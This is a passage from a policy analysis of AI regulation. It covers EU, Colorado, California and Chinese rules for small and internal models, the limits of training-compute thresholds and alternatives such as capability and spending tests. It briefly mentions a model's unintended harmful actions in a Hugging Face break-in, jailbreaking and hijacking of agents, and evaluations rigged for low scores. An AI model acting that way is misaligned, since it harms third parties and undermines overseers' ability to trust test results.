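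Disclosure alone would not stop a company from doing something dangerous, so the SAFE AI Act adds testing, emergency powers and liability. Its liability rule would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and may be the simplest way to deal with accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. A court would have to decide what the model did and whom it harmed, but would not need to decide whether the laboratory was testing the model or using it. Liability works poorly for catastrophic risks, however, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

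Regular reports and outside checks on internal use are therefore easier to justify than government approval every time a model changes. Congress could require approval only when a company gives a model a new kind of access, such as permission to start training runs without a human's consent. Everyday research would then not need approval, and an evaluator could check compliance using the company's access logs.

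## Which laws reach small or internal models because of how they are used?

A company that trains a tiny model to rank its own job applicants can have serious legal duties, even if the training took two seconds and nobody outside the company uses the model. The EU, Colorado and California all regulate tools that influence decisions about people's jobs, homes or loans, regardless of how much compute went into the tool. China's main rules on generative AI depend on whether the public can use the service.

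Much of the confusion about whether "AI law" covers small models comes from mixing up rules based on how a model is used with the rules for frontier models. For example, the AI Act's rules for hiring tools may cover a three-person firm's model even if its rules for general-purpose models do not.

### A hiring model in the EU

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a network with 1 million parameters on 20,000 old job applications of about 500 tokens each. It goes through the data ten times, which makes 10^8 tokens:

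6 × 10^6 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^14 operations

That is about 170 million times below the EU's 10^23 threshold. The network is not a general-purpose model, and as A&O Shearman pointed out, the Act does not regulate other models in their own right. But the company then adds software that reads new applications and shows its recruiters a ranked list. It now has an AI system, which it has put into service for its own use.

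The EU AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, specifically filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The recruitment entry does not mention compute, the number of users or whether anyone sells the system. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only files applications under the right vacancy. A tool that ranks candidates does not qualify, because the exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as how well someone is likely to work.

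The company is the system's provider because it built the system, and its deployer because it uses it. As provider, it must:

- manage the system's risks and check the training data for errors and bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security
- assess whether the system complies, which it can do itself for a hiring tool, and register it in an EU database

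The deployer must assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask what part the system played in the decision. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the lower figure applies to a small company.

A company that trains no models can have the same duties. If its recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking, the company has arguably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, which makes the company a provider under Article 25. Pistillo lists human resources among the departments where a frontier laboratory may use its internal models. A secret frontier model used for hiring could therefore become part of a high-risk system, regardless of its power.

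The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

Even after that, the Act exempts high-risk systems that were in service before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus presumably postponed it along with the duties. If so, a company that starts using a system to rank applicants in November 2027 could continue without complying, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 would have to comply.

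The delay does not affect the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025. One generally forbids employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, whatever the size of the model. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects on people.

### Which statistical tools are AI systems?

A tool can be high-risk only if it is an AI system in the first place. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it first published in February 2025 and formally adopted in July, describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

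- tools that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database, calculating a survey average or drawing a sales chart
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches moves using hand-written rules
- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

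The guidelines treat a spam filter that learns from labelled emails as an ordinary AI system, which fits the broad reading of the definition. This creates no duties for the filter's maker, since the Commission also says the Act imposes none for the vast majority of AI systems.

For hiring, the hard case is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. A company could use it to learn from past hires how much weight to give experience, qualifications and test scores. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, and say that long-established use suggests a system does only basic data processing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicted that companies would welcome the suggestion that regression might fall outside the definition, but found no obvious logic behind the examples.

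The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that regression stays within the Act when somebody uses it to make decisions about people. This is the better reading. The guidelines' passage on optimisation is about making calculations faster, which it distinguishes from adjusting a decision-making model. A regression that learns from past hires whom to recommend uses supervised learning, which the guidelines elsewhere list as an AI technique. They also give a candidate to hire as an example of an AI system's recommendation. An employer could still point to the paragraph that excludes any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may have to decide.

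Hand-written scoring rules are probably outside the definition. If the personnel manager decides that each year of experience earns two points and a degree earns five, the program infers nothing. But the guidelines include older medical expert systems, whose rules also came from human experts, so the boundary isn't entirely clear.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a constitutional challenge had led to a stay of enforcement because the state was likely to replace the law. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

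Colorado's act regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes outputs, such as scores or rankings, that help somebody decide about an individual. The definition doesn't require AI, so the act could cover the personnel manager's points program even though the program is probably not an AI system under EU law. The act excludes some ordinary software by name, including calculators, spam filters, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

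The duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking candidates. The act has no threshold for compute, revenue or release.

In Colorado, a company that builds a tool for itself and does not offer it to others is not a "developer", so it need not write documentation for customers. It is still a "deployer", because the term covers a business that uses the tool. (Under California's SB 53, a company deploys a model by making it available to somebody else.) The deployer must tell applicants about the tool in advance. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider,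 where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

Colorado also treats modified models very differently than the frontier laws do. A start-up becomes a developer if it deliberately changes a tool's intended use so that the tool influences consequential decisions. Fine-tuning an open language model to score tenants would count, even if it took a thousandth of the compute used to train the original. The company that trained the original would generally not be responsible for the new use. The attorney general proposed detailed rules in August. Byte Back (2026) reports that the proposed rules would extend duties to "midstream" developers and set standards for material influence. The act requires the state to adopt implementing rules by 1 January 2027.

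California regulates the same subject through its consumer privacy law. The state's privacy agency adopted the rules in 2025, and businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people in advance and, on request, explain the tool's role. In many cases they must also let people opt out, with an exception for hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

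California's rules cover less than Colorado's. They apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a tool that ranks job applicants falls outside them if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other evidence and has the power to overrule it. California's privacy law also covers only for-profit businesses, generally those with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue or a large trade in personal data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) adds that Colorado's act applies to several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

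The table shows how the three laws treat the Lyon company's network if an employer in each place built it for its own use.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model's size matter? | no | no | no |
| Does the employer's size matter? | only for fines and paperwork | no | yes, small businesses are mostly exempt |
| Does keeping the tool in-house avoid the rules? | no | only the developer's duties | no |
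| What if a recruiter makes the final decision? | still high-risk | covered if the ranking affects the outcome | not covered if the review is genuine |
| When do the duties begin? | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

So a 15-person firm in Denver has duties that the same firm in San Diego would avoid.

### China: services to the public and exports of technology

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They define the technology as models and related techniques that can generate such content, with no minimum size. A provider can be an individual and need not have trained the model. A student who offers a small open model through a public website is therefore a provider. The developers of AlienChat, who relied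 on foreign models, were also providers.

Providers must use lawful training data, label generated images and video, handle complaints and stop illegal content. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

Article 2 of China's generative AI measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Even China's most powerful model would be outside the measures as long as only its developer's staff used it, though other laws on data and security would still apply. The measures treat a company that serves the public through a programming interface as a provider but do not specify whether an interface sold to a single corporate client is a service to "the public". It probably isn't if only the client's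 staff use it.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 apply instead when restricted technology is transferred out of the country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, according to the commerce ministry's explanation, quoted by Xinhua's reporters Xie Xiyao and Huang Taoming (谢希瑶 and 黄韬铭, 2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry does not count giving foreigners access through a programming interface, website, app or online software service, or putting a lightweight version on a user's device.

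Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in the magazine 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the criteria for restricted models. Any one of these is enough:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten best models

The draft also has tests based on data and use. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Rong adds that the ban covers only high-performance agents, which the draft defines by abilities such as planning many steps or using hundreds of tools. Two agents built on the same model could therefore be treated differently because they serve different customers.

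The 2023 measures and the draft controls overlap surprisingly little:

| Situation | 2023 measures | Draft export controls |
|---|---|---|
| A small chatbot open to the mainland public | covered | not covered |
| A restricted model that only its developer's staff in China use | not covered | not covered |
| The same model, offered only to foreign customers through a website | not covered | not covered |
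| The same model, installed on a foreign customer's servers | not covered | covered |

Internal use can still count as an export if it crosses the border. A company that copies a restricted model to its own cloud abroad would need a licence, although the ministry says the company could use a nearly automatic procedure. The controls do not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

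Some companies had reason to fear a stricter draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The public consultation was due to close on 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

### Should use-based and frontier rules stay apart?

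Michelle Lopes Maldonado thinks legislators should keep frontier laws separate from laws about how AI is used. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Maldonado argues that frontier laws exist to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend more on how people use a system than on how it was built, and laws such as Colorado's deal with those problems. If frontier laws covered them too, the frontier category would become a catch-all and lose its focus on a few exceptional models. Maldonado would let the two kinds of law refer to each other where that helps.

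The Lyon company's network could treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but it can't help anyone make a weapon, so a frontier safety framework for it would serve no purpose. A compute threshold low enough to include it would include nearly every model.

The separation works less well when someone uses a large general model for a small job, because rules for users can depend on facts that only the model's maker knows. Suppose an employer in Denver ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker never marketed it for hiring. Under Colorado's act, the employer has to explain the decision, but the maker has no duty to supply the information. The employer need only pass on technical details it has received from the maker, so a rejected applicant may learn little about why the chatbot ranked them low.

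Frontier laws also have to address use, so the contrast between how people build a system and how they use it is too simple. Laws like Colorado's do not apply when a laboratory's internal model writes the code for its successor, because no applicant, tenant or borrower is involved. If the law is to cover that use, frontier rules have to do it, as California's already do to some extent.

None of this justifies merging the thresholds, and Maldonado's cross-references could solve part of the problem. But a cross-reference helps only if the provision it refers to imposes a duty. EU law has such a duty, requiring even lower-tier providers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. An American legislature could copy that duty without requiring a safety framework from every developer of a general model.

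## Does training compute pick out the most dangerous models?

Training compute is only a rough guide to which models are most dangerous. Among general-purpose models from the same year, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. But the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, and a model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can get hold of it. By late 2026, some open models probably trained with less than 10^26 operations scored close to the best closed ones.

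### The case for compute

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits training compute with clear strengths. Engineers have fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and companies that run data centres may be able to check it. By contrast, test results exist only after training, and effects on the public only after release, so a law that relied on either could hardly require precautions during training.

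Compute also tracks ability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* prefers compute to parameter count and data set size because it correlates most closely with performance and is difficult to manipulate. Epoch AI tested the correlation by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that the models ranged from less than 10^24 operations to nearly 4 × 10^25. But Epoch had to leave out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models score lower for the same compute. So the correlation is good within a generation of models but much weaker across generations.

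Small developers fall outside a compute threshold because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield argues that such a threshold puts little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Belfield assumes that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it still covers only a few systems. California's threshold, however, stays at 10^26 operations unless the legislature amends it.

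Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. They think it may work best as an initial filter, to "cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Their March 2025 list of frontier models helps explain why compute is not enough on its own, because it includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained its much larger 2026 models on a little over 32 trillion.

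### How many models exceed the thresholds?

The first model in Epoch's data trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which Epoch estimates used 4.6 × 10^26. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts still placed only a few models above that threshold, though other major laboratories would probably cross it soon.

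Most of the larger numbers in this debate are forecasts. The 2027 and 2030 figures come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the 2028 figure comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | mid-2025 | 33 | count of public models, mostly with rough compute estimates |
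| 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 (10 to 80) | forecast |
| 10^25 | end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | forecast |
| 10^26 | start of 2030 | about 235 (61 to 528) | forecast |

The two forecasts are not independent, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mainly uses Epoch's data. Epoch's central forecast assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Its low and high scenarios vary investment and the number of models, both overall and near the frontier. Epoch counts separate training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one. It also leaves out unannounced models, so purely internal models are missing from every row of the table.

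Developers of leading models disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether the forecast for 2027 is on course. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Grok 3's. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that frontier training compute grows five-fold a year. That rate covers the whole period since 2020, so it could hide a recent slowdown. Alternatively, the largest recent runs may be secret.

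Maldonado takes the forecasts as evidence that the threshold would cover too many models. It was meant for a handful but would soon cover a couple of hundred, and developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk would have to pay for risk frameworks and audits. That conclusion follows only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is still dangerous when 200 others can do the same. And if training efficiency tripled every year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 would match one that took 8 × 10^27 in 2025, which would make it far more capable than Grok 3.

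Maldonado could reply that the 200th such model adds little to the risk from the first 199, and that society may have better defences by then. That is a reasonable argument for lighter duties. But the forecasts show only that officials will have many more models to supervise, not that most of them will be harmless.

There is better evidence of over-inclusion at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch's list of 33 models includes the original GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations and is now far behind the frontier. It also includes Google's video generator Veo 3, though Epoch calls its compute estimate for that model speculative. Veo 3 can make convincing fakes, but it can't explain how to make a weapon or break into a network.

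Compute is also a poor guide to how models above the threshold rank. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

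### Capable models below 10^26

DeepSeek was the standard example of under-inclusion in 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although tests by CAISI found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a hijacking, an attacker takes control of an AI agent by planting text in a web page or file. In a jailbreak, the user finds wording that gets past the model's refusals. Two equally capable models can pose different risks because one is easier to misuse in these ways, and no compute threshold can separate them.

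Developers of open models publish enough detail for some rough calculations. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model in the series, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

V4-Pro's calculated training compute is less than a tenth of California's threshold and 6% below the EU's. The calculation uses a minimum token count and leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, so V4-Pro has probably crossed the EU's threshold but is very unlikely to be near California's.

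Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is bigger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Without the number of training tokens, we can only guess its training compute.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Main training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
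| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 160 trillion (needed to reach the threshold) | 1.0 × 10^26 |

K3 is not a frontier model under California's SB 53 unless Moonshot used about five times as much data as DeepSeek, or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on Artificial Analysis's general index, and that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better, scoring 55 on Artificial Analysis according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while three other leading closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53. If K3.1 Pro took about as much compute as K3, SB 53 would not cover one of the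 most capable models in the world.

Hacking ability comes closer to measuring danger than a general index does. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. This has not yet led to obvious everyday harm. Epoch's polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but polls like these would be a poor way to detect a rare attack on a power grid.

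### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep getting the same ability from less training compute by improving the network's architecture, the training method and especially the data. The table shows how much compute it would take in future to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today, at different yearly gains in efficiency.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
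|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

If efficiency triples each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from $139 million to about $15 million. Epoch also finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall to match, the cost drops to about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

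Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three earlier estimates of roughly three- to four-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to six-fold. Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six-fold, but its methods allow anything from no gain to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses ten-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold. Tripling is therefore a cautious assumption. All of these figures describe past gains, so using them for 2028 is a forecast.

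MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It compares the first model to reach a level of ability with models that later match it using less training compute. One commenter objected that the result mostly reflects a few models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency. This is a good objection to the estimate as a measure of scientific progress, but the speed of catching up is arguably more relevant to judging a legal threshold, because it determines how soon a model below the threshold can match one above it.

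*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's, though it uses at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If the two had the same amount of training data, the newer model would have needed about a third of the compute. DeepSeek attributes the newer model's performance partly to better data selection.

Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at 10^16 operations the gain might be only 20-fold. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with model size. As Ho notes, the experiments used at most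 10^18 operations, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, a start-up with 10^25 operations will benefit much more than a hobbyist.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation can save even more compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities with only 3% of its training compute. BERT was small by current standards, so the same ratio may not apply to a frontier model.

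Adding this saving to the yearly gains in the table would be a mistake, because those gains may already include part of it. Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured progress, and that data includes text written by stronger models. Some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't account for all of it.

Distillation copies an ability that another model already has, so somebody must first have trained that teacher model, often at great expense. A compute threshold can therefore still alert officials when a dangerous ability first appears. But the laws mostly don't count the teacher's compute toward the new model's total, so the threshold can miss models that acquire the ability later and doesn't provide lasting control. For hacking, Epoch's comparison suggests that officials would have about half a year before an open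 model catches up.

### More computation when answering

A developer or user can also improve results after training by letting the model reason through more steps, or make many attempts and keep the best. The computation this takes doesn't count as training compute. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 10^18 operations in total, or ten thousand times as many.

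Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 ignore the computation a model uses to answer questions. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can compensate with more computation per question. There is some measured evidence of a general shift toward gains from this kind of computation. Epoch's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

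Extra attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. In hacking, an attempt either gets into the target system or fails, so an attacker can run a mediocre model a thousand times and use the one attempt that works. In biology, checking each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory. A model's danger therefore depends partly on the task and the user's budget, and the developer knows neither when it calculates training compute. The computing needed for repeated attempts is also getting cheaper. Epoch reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

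### The SB 1047 veto and small specialised models

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Biology is the clearest case. Epoch looked for models above 10^25 operations in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. If a specialised model could help design a dangerous virus, a general threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would miss it. SB 53, which the governor signed a year after the veto, has no equivalent of Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological data, so it does not meet the governor's objection.

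Defenders of compute thresholds, including Bommasani and colleagues and Ansari, reply that compute is only a first screen, to which officials can add closer tests. But a second test applied only to models above the threshold can exempt harmless large models without catching dangerous small ones. The reply therefore works only if the law can also bring in models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, but California has no way to include them.

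Simply lowering the threshold would be a crude remedy. By mid-2025, Epoch knew of hundreds of models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations, and probably no more than a few of them could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Who checks the figures?

The thresholds depend on numbers that developers calculate and report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical system in the EU, the United States or the UK for checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. Bommasani and colleagues warn about rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. They note that many companies concluded that earlier AI rules in New York did not apply to them.

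Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but not precisely enough to settle a close case. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. In a test, its benchmark method estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. With the average error, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could appear to have used anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

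Ansari considers several ways to check the computing itself:

- Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. They don't cover a developer's own data centres, and no single company sees a run that the developer has divided among several.
- Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work.
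- Electricity meters can reveal a large computing cluster, but can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.
- Chips could count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way. This would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

False reporting matters less for the largest laboratories, because their models are so far above the threshold that they have little reason to dispute it. A developer just over the threshold would be most tempted to underreport, and could do so by leaving some reinforcement learning out of its count or assuming a lower chip speed. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a model was trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations or 1.05 × 10^26.

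Checking training compute is even harder for an internal model, because outsiders have no benchmark scores to estimate it from. But even a secret training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and leaves records of chips, electricity and staff time. A law could require developers to keep those records and show them to an inspector, and this would not depend on new hardware.

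## Would another test draw a better line, and who could update it?

Lawmakers could replace or supplement compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do, how much its developer spends, or how many people use it. Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but nobody can apply them reliably until the model exists. Spending tests work well for the internal models of large laboratories but leave out small companies, while tests based on user numbers exclude internal models.

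Ideally, a test would apply before a model causes harm and let developers know in advance whether the law covers them. Both goals are hardest to meet for small, internal models. Suppose a security company with 50 employees distils a model from a stronger one, using 2 × 10^24 operations at a cost of about $2.8 million. Only the company's staff use the model, and they use it to look for flaws in clients' software. It is as good at hacking as the best models were a year ago. The company has $20 million in annual revenue and spends $12 million a year on AI research.

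The model's training compute is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's frontier threshold. But a thief who copied the weights could do a lot of damage with them.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test can compare a model with the best current models or with a fixed level of ability. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard uses the best current models. The security company's model matches last year's best models but not this year's, so it would probably not meet the standard, even though its hacking skills are as dangerous as they were when only the leading laboratories had them.

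A fixed test would cover the company. Executive Order 14110 had one in its main definition, which included models that performed well at tasks such as automated hacking. But more models pass a fixed test every year, so it eventually covers much of the industry.

The choice of test depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they fear abilities that nobody has seen before, the definition should change as the most advanced models change. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a direct way to do this, modelled on American chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from an official list as new. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. If lawmakers instead fear a known danger, such as automated hacking, a model shouldn't leave the category just because better ones exist.

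Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to consult industry, write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, and update it regularly. The definition should identify both today's technological frontier and the models that pose the greatest risks, while keeping the category small, but those two aims can conflict. The security company's model is behind the frontier and still risky, so CAISI would have to decide which aim took priority.

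### Designation by the European Commission

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model for the systemic-risk tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size and test results, its estimated training cost and energy use, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, as Bommasani and colleagues note.

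Designation is the EU's main way to deal with a capable model below 10^25 operations, and it applies to companies of any size. It works best for models that outsiders can examine. If a start-up released a surprisingly strong model, the panel could test it within days. But the security company's model has no outside users or published test results, and the company doesn't have to notify the Commission because the model is below the threshold. The Commission would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an accident.

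Some EU rules would still apply to the company if its engineers worked in the Union. The exception for internal processes would probably not cover it, because its clients depend on the model's work. If the model is general enough, the company is a provider in the lower tier and must keep technical documentation. But those rules would not require it to protect the weights from theft, which is the precaution that matters most here.

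### The circularity problem

Frontier laws exist partly to make developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a law covers only models that have such abilities, a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a test based on dangerous abilities rewards developers for not looking for them. A developer that looks hard may bring itself under the law, while one that doesn't look can say it had no reason to think the law applied. Discouraging that search would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about their models. Dangerous tendencies may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a law that waits for a finished model's results can't require precautions during the training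 run.

A law can avoid the circle by using something measurable to decide who must run the tests, as the EU does with its compute presumption. Legislators could also set a low compute threshold for a cheap, standard set of tests and keep the expensive duties for models that do badly on safety. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, the security company would have to test its model's hacking skills. A developer that had spent at least $1.4 million on training could presumably afford that. But a company could stay below the threshold by distilling a smaller model with less compute.

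The results would also depend on who ran the tests. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model poor tools and few attempts. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce risk evaluations, but for an internal model they would need the developer's permission or a legal right of access. California is building up a supply of possible testers. According to its Governor, the recently signed SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, also recently signed, creates a state register of AI auditors.

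### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make coverage depend mainly on the developer. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at broadly capable models, which would exclude a company that spent the money on image recognition for factories, for example. The figure is illustrative, and they say a law could instead count only spending on computing.

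They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on continuous monitoring and on the systems around it. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so many financial rules apply to the institution.
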